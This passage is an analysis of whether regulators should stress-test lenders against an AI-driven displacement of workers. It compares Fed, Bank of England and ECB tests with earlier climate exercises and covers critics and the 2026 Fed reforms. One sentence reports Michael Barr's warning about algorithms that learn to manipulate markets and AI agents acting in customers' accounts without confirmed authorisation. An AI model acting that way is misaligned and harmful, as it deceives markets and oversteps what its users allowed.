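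The borrowers may, however, be safe. The Bank of England concluded in November 2026 that UK households and businesses "remain resilient overall", although some would be less able to withstand further shocks. Hall had told the Committee that a shock to the UK would not be as disastrous as the one in 2007 and 2008, because households, companies and banks were in better shape. Dave Ramsden, a Bank deputy governor, said at the January hearing that people with higher incomes were saving more, while those at the bottom were hardly saving at all. If AI affects professionals first, many of the affected households will be among those with the most savings.

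Savings can carry a household through a few months of searching for work, but they would run out if the next job paid half as much. The other reassurances are similarly limited because they rest on borrowers' present incomes, which the shock would change. The trade body for British private equity pointed out that its industry had come through past crises, but the Bank observed that private markets have never faced a broad economic stress at their current size. This gap in the evidence does not mean that losses would be large, but an exercise would be one way to find out.

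### Exposures that nobody adds up

If an AI product took half of a software company's customers, the losses could reach a bank that holds mortgages on the employees' homes, a private credit fund that has lent to the company, and a life insurer that has invested in the fund. The bank's supervisor can ask about the mortgages and the insurer's supervisor about the investment. Neither would necessarily learn that the mortgages and the investment depend on the same company, or on hundreds of companies with the same weakness.

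Officials accept that they have blind spots of this kind. Oakes would not expect the Bank to have in-depth knowledge of private markets, which it does not regulate and which she put at about half of the market. Hall was more positive, saying that the Bank had studied private markets for two and a half years through the banks and insurers it does regulate, tracing bank lending at every level from the fund manager down to the indebted company the fund owns. But he expected the Bank to learn more from the system-wide exercise, because it could question the funds directly.

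In the first system-wide exercise, banks told the Bank of England that they would pull back from supplying cash to the markets in a crisis, which an outsider could not have learned from their balance sheets. Ramsden called this the key insight of the exercise and one of the main reasons the Bank later published proposals on gilt repo, the market in which investors borrow against UK government bonds. He said that funds take part voluntarily because they want to show they are resilient and to learn what the rest of the system looks like.

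This argument works better for system-wide exercises in general than for one about AI. Oakes and Hall were describing how little outsiders know about private markets, and the private markets exercise is already filling that gap without a scenario in which AI takes people's jobs. A separate AI exercise would add something only if AI connects loans that other exercises treat as unrelated, such as the mortgage and the software loan in the example. The November 2026 report does warn that AI is deepening interconnections and making it more likely that several weaknesses will cause trouble at once, but those connections run mainly through AI financing and shared technology suppliers.

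### What an exercise teaches and what it costs

A stress test can produce useful data even if its numbers are badly wrong, as the Dutch questionnaire on borrowers' industries did. An AI exercise would make lenders find out what their mortgage customers now do for a living and how much of a company's revenue comes from work that AI could do. It would also influence lenders directly. Hall valued stress tests partly because the Bank could use them to tell the industry to concentrate on a problem.

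The climate work offers some evidence that such benefits last. Bank of England supervisors were still collecting data on climate risk four years after the 2021 exercise, and Ramsden could tell MPs that around half of banks' high loan-to-value mortgage lending was on homes in energy band D or below. Oakes asked the climate team how a sharp market correction would affect British shares, given how many are in oil and gas companies, and the team produced an analysis. This suggests that people who have learned to analyse how one transition affects financial markets can apply the skill to related questions.

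A central bank also loses skills when its priorities change. By January 2026 the Bank had not repeated its 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario. The MP Luke Murphy cited a *Financial Times* report that the Bank had cut staff hours on climate risk by a third and that several senior people had resigned. Bailey replied that the Bank had not ignored climate but had to balance its resources now that other risks had become higher priorities. Ramsden described the change as "mainstreaming", meaning that the work continues as part of ordinary supervision.

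Their answers weaken the claim that an exploratory exercise imposes little burden. A bank with a poor result does not have to hold back dividends, but the exercise takes up the time of a limited number of specialists. By Ramsden's account, a system-wide exercise takes place every two years, so an AI scenario would displace another one. Bailey gave almost exactly this reason for not repeating the climate exercise, as the Bank had given priority to other exploratory scenarios, including private markets. Exploratory results can also lead to new rules, as the gilt repo proposals show, and firms would bear the cost of those.

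An AI exercise could also take too long. The Bank announced the private markets exercise in December 2025 and expects to publish the final report in 2027. If an AI exercise follows and takes as long, its results might not appear until 2028 or 2029. Korinek's rapid scenario, counted from June 2025, has AGI arriving between 2026 and 2030. For anyone who takes that scenario seriously, a smaller calculation by the supervisor's own staff, like the ECB's climate test, has the advantage of speed. It would teach supervisors less about how lenders would react, but they could repeat it every few months as AI changed.

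### What authorities have begun

The Bank of England has come closest to planning an AI transition test, although the evidence is thin. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported that the Bank intended to war-game the economic and financial effects of a full-blown AI shock, amid fears of vast job losses and damage to many businesses. The Bank would also consider adding the results to its bank stress tests, to capture a surge in defaults by households and companies. Adding them would go beyond an exploratory exercise, because the Bank uses its main stress test to set capital. The report relied on one unnamed person, but in April the Bank confirmed that it was running scenario analysis and simulations on AI (Insurance Journal, 2026).

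By October the prospect of a dedicated exercise was less definite. AI was only one option for the next system-wide exercise, according to a Claims Journal report that relied on three unnamed people. The firm decisions that followed in November were about cyber attacks. The Bank is adding frontier AI to its 2027 operational test and preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate their responses to several cyber incidents at once, according to Business Quarter.

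In the United States, the Federal Reserve has begun writing AI scenarios without involving banks. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, described the work at a conference in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Staff are using simplified economic models to generate "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). Warsh added that many other outcomes were possible and that the scenarios probably omit the one that will prove most accurate.

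Warsh outlined three paths, summarised in Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). In the best, growth is above its long-run average, workers and owners share the gains, and the economy stays close to full employment. In the second, the AI transition shock, growth is also above average, but automation displaces workers and unemployment rises. The third is the disappointment shock. Rugaber (2026) noted in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that Warsh spent more time on the downsides than in earlier speeches.

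These scenarios are part of the Fed's thinking about growth, jobs and interest rates. To turn the displacement path into a stress test, staff would still have to add industries, occupations and defaults.

Barr spoke about financial stability on the same day, in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), his fourth speech in a year devoted entirely to AI. According to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), the dangers he described included trading models that behave like a herd, algorithms that learn to manipulate markets, and AI agents that try to act in customers' accounts when the bank cannot confirm that the customer has authorised them. The Fed had just published a survey in which 87% of its contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, citing cyber attacks, complicated AI financing and the possibility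 that weak AI earnings would drag down the stock market. Seven weeks earlier, Barr had urged governments and businesses to prepare for job losses, but the Fed has not announced a test of what those losses would do to lenders.

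## The case for relying on existing tests, and the case against AI scenarios

Every year the Federal Reserve tests how the largest American banks would fare if unemployment reached about 10%. People who doubt that regulators need a separate AI exercise disagree about what to do instead. Some would expand the existing tests to cover the damage AI might cause. Others would keep supervisors away from AI scenarios and regard the climate exercises as a mistake.

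### The Bank of England's offer

Sarah Breeden answered the Treasury Committee's call for AI-specific stress tests in a letter dated 1 April 2026. She agreed that stress tests are a valuable way to study AI, particularly because its future is so uncertain, but did not promise a dedicated one. Bank of England staff are working out a range of plausible outcomes for the economy and financial markets. She expects this work to ensure that the Bank's "broader approach to stress testing, including system-wide exercises" covers a wide range of AI outcomes.

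The staff are studying AI investment, development and adoption, so their work should cover both AI that disappoints investors and AI that displaces workers. Breeden also said that fears of AI disruption had already contributed to a fall in software shares, and that private credit funds had been lending more to software companies. The Bank was therefore watching borrowers that AI might harm as well as the companies building it.

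Breeden gave no figures or dates and did not explain how the staff's findings would enter a test. A simple method would be to compare each AI scenario with the recession that banks already face. Suppose the worst AI scenario has unemployment at 8% and house prices down by 20%. If the regular test already has 8.5% and 28%, a separate AI test of the banks would probably add little. If the AI scenario has unemployment at 12%, the Bank could make the regular test harsher. (All these numbers are invented.)

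Checking whether an AI scenario falls within the range of past stress tests would cost much less than a new exercise, and the results would feed into a test that already affects bank capital. But comparing one variable at a time can miss an unfamiliar combination. High unemployment and high interest rates might each fall within the range of past tests even if no test had combined them.

### What the Fed's recession covers

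The Fed's annual test offers the best-documented evidence for relying on existing tests. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) describes a severe global recession that begins when investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk. Share prices collapse, households buy less, and businesses cut jobs and investment. The same document contains quarterly data back to 2000, so it is possible to compare the scenario with what happened in and after the 2008 crisis:

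| | 2008 crisis and aftermath | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| Fall in GDP | about 4% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 31%, over five years | 30%, over two years |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 39% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 47% | 58% |
| Time for unemployment to fall from its peak to 8% | 33 months | 18 months |

The Fed already tests banks against a scenario about as bad as the worst recession most Americans can remember, with larger losses in financial markets. The unemployment rate in that test is almost the same as the 10.2% in the Citrini scenario, an investment research firm's imagined account of AI displacing office workers.

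In results the Federal Reserve (2026) published in June, the 32 banks would lose about $708 billion. Their combined capital ratio, which here counts only common equity, the most dependable kind of capital, would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%. Every bank would stay above the regulatory minimum of 4.5%. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in the Federal Reserve (2026) announcement that the results "underscore the strength of the banking system".

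A loss of $708 billion does so little damage because banks keep earning money during a recession. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* projects that they would earn $719 billion over nine quarters, after expenses but before losses, which is just enough to cover the losses. The capital ratio still dips because many of the losses come early, but it recovers to 12.7% by the end.

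Together, the banks could absorb much larger losses on mortgages and business loans than the Fed projects. It projects losses of 1.5% on ordinary mortgages and 9% on business loans, or about $22.5 billion and $158 billion. If AI tripled the mortgage losses and doubled those on business loans, the extra $203 billion would equal 1.6% of the banks' $12.6 trillion of risk-weighted assets. Even if the banks took all of those extra losses before their combined capital ratio reached its low point, and got no tax relief, the ratio would be about 9.6%, still more than twice the minimum.

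This calculation is rough and uses invented multiples, but it is a strong argument against assuming that an AI transition shock would bring down the large American banks. It is a weaker argument about any particular bank. First Citizens, which bought much of the failed Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, including its technology lending business, would fall to 6.7%, the lowest ratio of the 32. The average also doesn't show how much a bank with depleted capital would cut its lending.

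The Fed called the scenario similar in severity to the previous year's. Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, disagreed and placed the proposed scenario at the low end of past tests in a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025). In February, Barr (2026) added that several changes to the Board's models had made the test less severe. The Fed's models also project higher income in a recession if banks have recently been earning more, so a run of good years makes the banks look safer.

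### What a single unemployment rate leaves out

Only one of the scenario's 28 variables is an unemployment rate, and it covers everyone in the country aged 16 or over. A rate of 10% could mean that builders, waiters and shop assistants have lost their jobs, as in many recessions, or that accountants and programmers have. These groups owe different kinds of debt to different lenders.

The Fed projects loss rates from 1.5% on ordinary mortgages to 17.1% on credit cards, based partly on how those loans performed in the past. Past performance would be a poorer guide to losses if the newly unemployed were mainly professionals with large mortgages. Raising the test's unemployment rate from 10% to 12% would not solve this problem, because the projected losses would still roughly follow the old pattern.

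How long unemployment stays high also matters. After the 2008 crisis, unemployment took 33 months to fall from its peak to 8%. In the scenario it takes 18 months, helped by economic growth of about 4% a year. The unemployment rate also doesn't reflect pay cuts, since a former lawyer working in a shop counts as employed.

The pandemic showed that unemployment and financial distress can be only loosely connected. In the second quarter of 2020, unemployment averaged 13%, well above the peak in the 2026 scenario. Yet house prices rose, and real disposable income grew at an annualised rate of 46% because the government sent households large amounts of money. The designers of an AI scenario would have to decide whether the government would make such payments again, and for how long. That decision could matter more than the choice between 10% and 12% unemployment.

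Interest rates raise a similar problem. The Fed's model derives them partly from unemployment and inflation, so a jump in unemployment causes a large cut in rates. In the scenario, the prime rate, on which many business and consumer loans are based, falls from 7% to 3.1%. A company with a $100 million loan at the prime rate would see its annual interest fall from $7 million to $3.1 million as its sales shrank. If AI instead pushed interest rates up, as Korinek expects, a rise of two percentage points would increase the company's annual interest to $9 million, almost three times as much as in the Fed's scenario.

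Finally, the 32 participants are all banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets. The test estimates these banks' losses on their own loans, including loans to other lenders, but does not examine whether a life insurer could pay its policyholders or whether a private credit fund would stop lending to companies that need to refinance. The Bank of England's private markets exercise is meant to cover some of these risks, but it does not include an AI transition shock.

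Fed governor Lisa Cook has suggested a way to explore such gaps without disturbing the main test. In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Cook (2026) said she hoped the Fed would make exploratory scenarios part of its supervision. These would focus on particular sources of stress, cover a wider range of economic conditions than the annual test, and not directly determine capital requirements. Cook did not mention AI, but an AI transition scenario would fit this description well.

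### Why supervisors might leave AI alone

Opponents of AI scenarios can accept that the Fed's test has gaps and still think supervisors would fill them badly. These opponents make four main arguments.

The first objection is that an AI stress test would present speculation as measurement. To estimate mortgage losses, modellers might guess that between 2% and 10% of borrowers lose their jobs to AI, that between 5% and 30% of those borrowers default, and that lenders lose between 10% and 40% of each defaulted loan. None of these ranges is absurd. Multiplying the low figures gives a loss of 0.01% of the mortgage book, and multiplying the high ones gives 1.2%, which is 120 times as much. A published estimate of 0.4% would look like a measurement, but it would mostly reflect the assumptions the modellers chose.

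Ordinary stress tests have this weakness too. The Fed's 2025 scenario paired 10% unemployment with a 7.8% fall in GDP. Its 2026 scenario paired the same unemployment rate with a 4.6% fall, largely because the Fed used a new model. But economists can check such models against past recessions, and they have no past AI transition to check AI models against. Publishing the whole range would be more honest than publishing one number, though a bank could not use a range this wide to work out how much capital it needs.

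The economist John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution made a more basic objection to climate stress tests in *The Fallacy of Climate Financial Risk* (2021), a Project Syndicate essay. He argued that losses threaten the financial system only if they are large and unexpected enough to wipe out the equity and long-term debt of many institutions, so that short-term creditors run. He saw no evidence that the climate would cause such losses within five or ten years, which is as far ahead as regulators can sensibly judge a balance sheet, since nobody has yet made the loans that would go bad in 2100. He suspected that officials were using financial regulation to bring in climate policies that voters would otherwise reject.

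Cochrane's point about timing applies less to AI. Korinek's rapid scenario falls within five years, and many of the loans at risk already exist. Cochrane's point about runs is harder to answer. If AI ruined a thousand software companies, their shareholders and the funds that lent to them could lose a great deal without causing a financial crisis. Advocates of an AI exercise need to explain how the losses would reach institutions that depend on short-term funding, or why losses elsewhere would cut off credit to healthy borrowers.

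Cochrane has long wanted banks to fund themselves with much more equity, which would protect them whatever caused the next crisis, so supervisors would not need to know whether AI, a war or a pandemic was coming. For the 32 banks in the Fed's test, an extra percentage point of capital would be about $126 billion, more than five times their projected mortgage losses. But more bank capital would not protect insurers or investment funds, or show supervisors where the exposures were.

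### Mandates and the retreat from climate work

The next objection is that publishing scenarios can make a central bank appear to take sides on decisions that belong to elected governments, such as how to tax carbon or support displaced workers. In the United States, this objection has largely prevailed on climate. The Fed joined the NGFS in December 2020 and left in January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. It said the network had increasingly taken up issues outside the Fed's statutory mandate.

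The Fed also ran a pilot climate exercise with six of the largest American banks in 2023, but did not make it a regular test. In October 2025 the Fed and two other federal bank regulators withdrew their 2023 principles for managing climate risk at banks with more than $100 billion in assets. They argued that existing rules already required banks to manage all their material risks, and that separate climate principles could distract from other risks. Regulators who wanted to avoid separate AI tests could make almost the same argument.

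The objection that these tests exceed regulators' mandates is weaker for AI than for climate. Congress has told the Fed to pursue maximum employment, so the possibility that AI will displace millions of workers is relevant to its job. Kevin Warsh's staff at the Fed, which abandoned its climate work, are already writing AI scenarios. Supervisors are also responsible for whether banks can survive loan defaults, whatever causes them. It would be harder to justify using an AI exercise to recommend a tax on automation or to discourage companies from adopting AI.

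The American experience shows that such work is politically fragile. An exercise needs several years to build data and expertise, but a new government or chairman can end it much sooner. Supervisors who wanted an AI exercise to last would have good reason to confine it to loan losses.

The fourth argument is that an exploratory exercise may come to influence capital requirements and lending. If it showed large losses on loans to call centres, politicians and supervisors would be tempted to demand more capital against those loans. Banks would then charge call centres more or turn them away, and some would fail sooner. Lenders might even start treating an applicant's occupation as a warning sign.

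Such steering could easily harm the wrong borrowers. An AI exposure score estimates how much of a job AI can do, but not whether the worker will become redundant or more productive. The worry is realistic, since the Bank of England was reported in March to be considering whether to add the results of its AI scenarios to its bank stress tests. A firm commitment to keep the results out of capital requirements would help only as long as supervisors kept it.

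Opponents can add that there is no emergency. The economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, has argued that American households and banks are in a stronger position than in 2007. But Furman was discussing the end of the AI boom, not the displacement of workers by AI. Strong balance sheets help in both cases, but in a bust most households would lose wealth and keep their wages, so they could go on paying their mortgages, whereas displaced workers would lose the income they use to make those payments.

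### How the September 2026 reforms change the choice

Putting an AI scenario into the main US stress test has recently become harder. On 30 September 2026 the Fed's Board voted 6–1 to reform the test (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will invite public comment every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's results over two years when setting the bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold because of the test. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

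Bowman has defended the reforms as a matter of public accountability. In a February speech, she said the proposals would disclose the models, the scenarios and the framework for designing them, and would make capital requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). Banks have difficulty planning their lending and dividends when their requirements change sharply each year, and they have no good way to challenge mistakes in a secret model. Banking groups, which had sued the Fed over these issues in December 2024, welcomed the new rules.

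Barr cast the only vote against. He had warned a year earlier that the new limits on scenario design would make the test easier to game and less able to probe unusual risks. Cook had said that if the Fed published a scenario before recording the banks' holdings, a bank could temporarily rearrange its securities to reduce its projected losses. A bank could do the same with an AI scenario by selling its software loans in the autumn and buying them back in the spring.

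The Fed's design framework is a further obstacle. In the version the Fed proposed in 2025 and adopted with few changes, unemployment generally peaks after six to eight quarters, house prices reach their lowest point after eight to ten, and commercial property prices fall by 30% to 45%. These ranges suit a deep recession followed by a recovery, and leave little room for a scenario in which unemployment climbs slowly for five years while GDP and interest rates rise. Averaging results across years would also dilute the effect of an unusual scenario. If an AI shock added two percentage points to a bank's projected capital loss in one year's test, and the next year's test used an ordinary recession, the two-year average would rise by only one point.

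Predictability is useful when a stress test sets capital requirements, but a test meant to uncover new dangers has to be less predictable, so several critics of the reforms would separate the two purposes. In September 2025, Barr proposed that the Fed stop basing capital levels directly on stress test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the advocacy group Better Markets, took a similar view, according to 鲍. Appel wanted the Fed to use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, instead of relying on what he considered an increasingly hollow exercise to set capital.

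The reforms make it difficult for the Fed to follow the Bank of England in widening its regular tests to cover AI. The Fed can still make an ordinary recession more severe within the permitted ranges. But to test what happens when professionals lose their incomes for years while interest rates stay high, it will probably need a separate exploratory exercise of the kind Cook described.

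## What the climate exercises found, and how reliable it was

An exploratory exercise is worth running only if supervisors learn something they can use. The best evidence on whether they do comes from five climate exercises published between 2018 and 2024. The loss estimates were mostly moderate, and some of the supervisors who published them warned against taking them literally. The findings about missing data and weak models were more reliable and led some banks to change how they work.

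| Exercise | Who took part | Horizon | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch central bank, 2018 | 3 banks, 29 insurers, 50 pension funds | 5 years | Losses of up to 3% of tested assets at banks, 11% at insurers and 10% at pension funds |
| Bank of England, 2022 | 7 banks, plus large life and general insurers | 30 years | About £110 billion of extra loan losses at the banks if climate policy comes late |
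| ECB bank test, 2022 | 41 banks that projected losses | 3 years for the transition scenario | About €70 billion, including losses from floods, drought and heat |
| Federal Reserve pilot, 2024 | 6 banks | 10 years | Default probability up by 0.3 percentage points for companies and 1 point for commercial property |
| EU "Fit-for-55" analysis, 2024 | 110 banks, 2,331 insurers, 629 pension funds, about 22,000 investment funds | 8 years | Losses of 5% to 7% of tested assets, or 11% to 22% with an economic downturn added |

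### Moderate losses, for different reasons

In the double shock, which combines a high carbon price with a breakthrough in clean energy, Vermeulen and colleagues attributed nine of the Dutch insurers' 11 percentage points of losses to the effect of higher interest rates on bonds. But higher rates also reduce the present value of what insurers owe their policyholders, so when calculating solvency the team assumed that the two effects cancelled out. On that measure, the worst scenario for insurers was the confidence shock, in which nothing happens to energy. It lowered their solvency ratio by 16 percentage points from about 179%, leaving it far above the required 100%. The banks' capital ratio fell by slightly more than four points in the double shock, which the team also considered manageable.

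The double shock cost Dutch institutions €159 billion, according to VBDO (2018), a Dutch association for sustainable investment. Pension funds bore most of the loss because they owned the most shares. *The sensitivity of pension funds to carbon transition risk* (Dillema, Kolman and van Dijk, 2024) found losses of a similar size at Dutch pension funds. A carbon tax of €200 a tonne reduced the value of the funds' shares by 5.7%, and a tax of €400 by 9.1%, though individual funds could lose much more.

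In Britain, the seven banks expected their loan losses to more than double in the Late Action scenario, an increase of £110 billion over 30 years. About 40% of the losses came in the first five years of the transition. If the extra losses followed that pattern, they would average about £9 billion a year in those five years, compared with less than £4 billion a year if they were spread evenly over the 30 years. Across the scenarios, banks and insurers projected losses equal to 10% to 15% of their annual profits on average. The Bank of England concluded that they could bear the cost of the transition without a substantial effect on their capital.

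The ECB warned in its *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022) that its estimate of €70 billion in losses "significantly understates the actual risk". The scenarios contained no economic downturn, the banks' models captured climate only crudely, and supervisors did not adjust the banks' estimates as they might in an ordinary test. The loans and securities tested also made up only about a third of the banks' exposures. In the ordinary test a year earlier, 50 banks lost almost €400 billion, according to Sustainable Investor's *ECB climate stress tests find bank practices lacking*. Even if the untested two-thirds of exposures had lost money at the same rate as the rest, the climate total would have been about €210 billion, roughly half as much.

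The six banks in the American pilot estimated how much more likely their borrowers were to default if the world cut net emissions to zero by 2050 than if governments kept to existing policies. The pilot produced no loss total. The Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024) reports small average increases, but for nearly 2% of the 158,000 corporate loans, the probability of default rose by more than five percentage points in the worst year. British banks' losses were also uneven. They expected to write off 35% of their lending to mining, manufacturing, transport, and wholesale and retail trade on average over the 30 years, more than twice the rate for all their corporate loans.

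### Ten answers about one borrower

Large companies usually borrow from several banks, so supervisors could compare the percentage each bank expected to lose on its loans to the same company. In the British exercise, the highest estimates were on average about ten times the lowest.

American banks disagreed almost as much. For more than 20% of loans to borrowers they had in common, their estimates of the increase in default probability differed by more than one percentage point, and for almost 6% they differed by more than five. These gaps were larger than the typical estimated increase, which was half a point or less for most corporate loans.

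The banks' methods explain much of this. Most of the American banks added climate variables to their existing credit models, which are based on past relationships. Some banks modelled certain industries in detail, and several assumed that other industries would be unaffected. Many used models from outside vendors and struggled to check them because the vendors kept the details secret. In the euro area, the ECB found many cases in which a bank's default estimates hardly changed with the scenario.

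The data were also poor. About 70% of the emissions figures that euro area banks reported were proxies, such as estimates from industry averages, according to the ECB's *Main findings* (2022). Banks that used different methods or data suppliers sometimes reported very different emissions for the same company.

The exercises found weaknesses that supervisors could act on. About 60% of the euro area banks had no well-integrated framework for climate stress tests, and only 20% considered climate risk when they granted loans, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB publishes results of 2022 climate risk stress test*. The ECB compared each bank with similar ones and sent it an assessment of its weaknesses. It also planned guidance based on the best practice it had seen. In the British exercise, lenders questioned their large corporate customers and found a shortage of data on emissions and on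 plans to cut them.

Housing data give a rough measure of progress. In 2018 the Dutch team left out mortgages because it knew too little about the energy efficiency of buildings. In 2022 euro area banks could assign an energy rating to 87% of the property that secured their loans, although 65% of the banks had to use proxies. Some of this improvement would probably have happened without the exercises. Most of the evidence that the exercises changed banks' behaviour comes from the supervisors who ran them.

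### The downturn did most of the damage

The Fit-for-55 analysis, named after the EU's plan to cut emissions by 55% by 2030, makes it possible to separate the effect of the transition from that of a weak economy. All three of its scenarios assume that governments carry out the plan. In the first adverse scenario, investors abandon carbon-intensive companies, which then cannot raise the money to become cleaner. In the second, the same thing happens during an ordinary economic and financial downturn. The ECB's *Transition risk losses alone unlikely to threaten EU financial stability* (2024) gives these losses as a share of the assets tested:

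| | Baseline | Investors abandon carbon-intensive companies | The same, with a downturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 5.8% | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| Insurers | 2.2% | 5.2% | 18.8% |
| Pension funds | 3.0% | 6.4% | 21.5% |
| Investment funds | 4.0% | 6.1% | 15.8% |
| All | 3.9% | 6.0% | 15.8% |

Across the financial system, investors' flight added 2.1 percentage points to losses and the downturn added another 9.8. The authorities then estimated how losses would spread between institutions, for instance when an insurer owns shares in a fund that has lost money. Including these losses raised the total to 8.7% without the downturn and 20.7% with it. Investment funds lost the most, 25% in the worst case, while the banks' losses barely changed.

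Funcas' *Climate stress* (2025), a commentary from a Spanish research foundation, interprets the main result as showing that the direct effect of climate risks is small. This strengthens the case for relying on existing stress tests, since a standard recession scenario already covers most of the damage in the final column. But the designers added the downturn by assumption, so supervisors cannot use the exercise to judge how likely the transition is to cause one. In the Bank of England's Late Action scenario, by contrast, the sudden change in policy causes the recession, and rising unemployment and falling house prices led to heavy mortgage losses in the first five years.

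In *Climate Stress Testing* (2023), a survey of the field, Viral Acharya, Richard Berner and colleagues recommended more "compound risk" scenarios, in which a climate shock coincides with another kind of shock. They also wanted scenarios to let governments revise climate policy as conditions change, whereas most scenarios fix it in advance. A government facing a recession might postpone a carbon tax, for example, which would help carbon-intensive borrowers in the short run but make the later change more abrupt. Their other main recommendation was to build better models of how climate damage and economic damage feed into each other.

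### Firms that never react, in scenarios that last 30 years

Holding balance sheets fixed for 30 years is unrealistic, because a bank can stop lending to oil companies as its existing loans fall due. The Bank of England accepted that the assumption probably pushed up its loss estimates, but preferred it because it made the results easier to interpret.

The Bank asked separately how firms would react, and their reactions affected more than the size of the losses. Banks and insurers planned to reduce their exposure to mostly the same carbon-intensive industries in all three scenarios, including the one in which governments take no further action. If they all withdrew money from fossil fuels faster than renewable supply grew, energy could become scarce, and the economic damage would hurt their other borrowers. In the no-further-action scenario, in which warming continues, insurers' plans implied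 that about 7% of the households they covered could lose their insurance, and those households would then have trouble remortgaging. Assuming a fixed balance sheet can therefore exaggerate one lender's losses while leaving out the harm that lenders cause when they all protect themselves in the same way.

The ECB let banks change their balance sheets in its 30-year scenarios, according to Natixis' *ECB climate stress test unveils shortcomings in climate risk management*. But many banks had no clear long-term lending strategy to base these changes on, and their plans differed little between scenarios. Letting firms react therefore improves a stress test only if they have thought about how they would react.

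Cochrane's objection to distant horizons applies here too, since losses projected for the 2040s fall largely on loans that nobody has made yet. The ECB more or less conceded this when it told readers to treat its 30-year figures as a "qualitative yardstick" for the general trend. A long scenario can still help assess whether a bank's business is viable, because some strategic problems don't show up within five years. But it has little value for estimating the bank's losses beyond the life of its existing loans.

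### How much damage warming does

Other critics thought the scenarios understated the economic damage from climate change. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023), a report from Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter, argued that models used in finance left out many of the worst effects of warming, such as tipping points and mass migration. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, becomes hard to stop. Without these effects, the models could show implausibly little economic damage even in a much hotter world.

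The British results show the problem. Banks projected that their loan losses would be just over 50% above normal in the scenario with 3.3°C of warming, but more than twice normal if governments acted late to prevent it. The Bank of England gave several reasons not to conclude that banks should prefer dangerous warming to a late carbon tax. Most of the costs of warming would come after 2050, the scenario left out migration and conflict, and banks were worse at estimating physical damage than the effects of policy. General insurers also seem to have had difficulty estimating physical damage. Bank of England staff calculated that the increase in British insurance losses could be up to four times as large as insurers had projected.

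In November 2024 the NGFS published long-term scenarios with much larger losses. They used a new damage function, a formula that converts changes in the climate into lost economic output, from a *Nature* paper published that year by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz. The previous function used only average temperature. The NGFS explained that the new one added variations in temperature, annual rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rain, and allowed the damage to persist. Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the financial risks of fossil fuels, welcomed the change in *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* but considered the damage still too small and too smooth.

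Critics soon found that the results of the paper behind the new function were sensitive to data from a single country, Uzbekistan, and that those data contained errors. They also argued that the paper understated the uncertainty. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar weather and economic fortunes, so 100 regions close together provide less evidence than 100 unrelated ones. The authors corrected the data and method, and posted a revised analysis in August 2025. That month the NGFS told users about the criticism in a notice on its website, and said that the revision had had "limited impacts on results". On 3 December 2025 the authors retracted the original paper because the changes were "too substantial for a correction", according to the retraction notice quoted by Retraction Watch, a site that follows withdrawn research.

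The NGFS responded the same day. It told users to keep the retraction in mind when using the scenarios, announced that a new independent scientific committee would advise on future ones, and promised an updated method for the next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. It did not withdraw the affected figures. Roger Pielke Jr. objected in *A huge retraction, the usual playbook and reason for optimism*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, that the only proper course was to ignore them. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* responded to the wider attack on the field. It argued that a dispute over the right damage figure does not remove the threat.

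The retraction affects estimates of the damage from warming, including those that combine it with the cost of the transition. Almost all results for the transition alone are unaffected, as are the short-term scenarios. The Bank of England and the ECB used a much earlier generation of NGFS scenarios, according to Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, so the retraction does not change the results in the table above. But it does weaken the case for a single official set of scenarios, because when many central banks and companies take their damage estimates from the same source, one mistake affects all of them.

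### Asking the stock market instead

All five exercises require someone to write a scenario and estimate its effects on borrowers. CRISK, a measure developed by Hyeyoon Jung, Robert Engle and Richard Berner, avoids most of those steps by using share prices. It estimates how much capital a bank would be short of if the shares of fossil fuel companies fell sharply.

The researchers first measure how closely a bank's share price moves with a portfolio that loses value when investors turn against fossil fuels. They call the result the bank's climate beta. They then imagine that this portfolio falls by half over six months. In simplified form, the calculation is:

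CRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × W × 0.5^β

Here D is the bank's debt, W is the market value of its shares, β is its climate beta, and k is the share of its assets that capital should fund, often set at 8%. A positive result is a capital shortfall, and a negative one is a surplus.

A bank with debts of 900 and shares worth 100 has a surplus of 20 before any shock (0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 900). If its climate beta is 0.2, the shock reduces the value of its shares to about 87 and leaves a surplus of 8. If its beta is 0.5, its shares fall to about 71 and it has a shortfall of 7. Some banks would have a shortfall even without the shock, so the change matters as well as the final figure.

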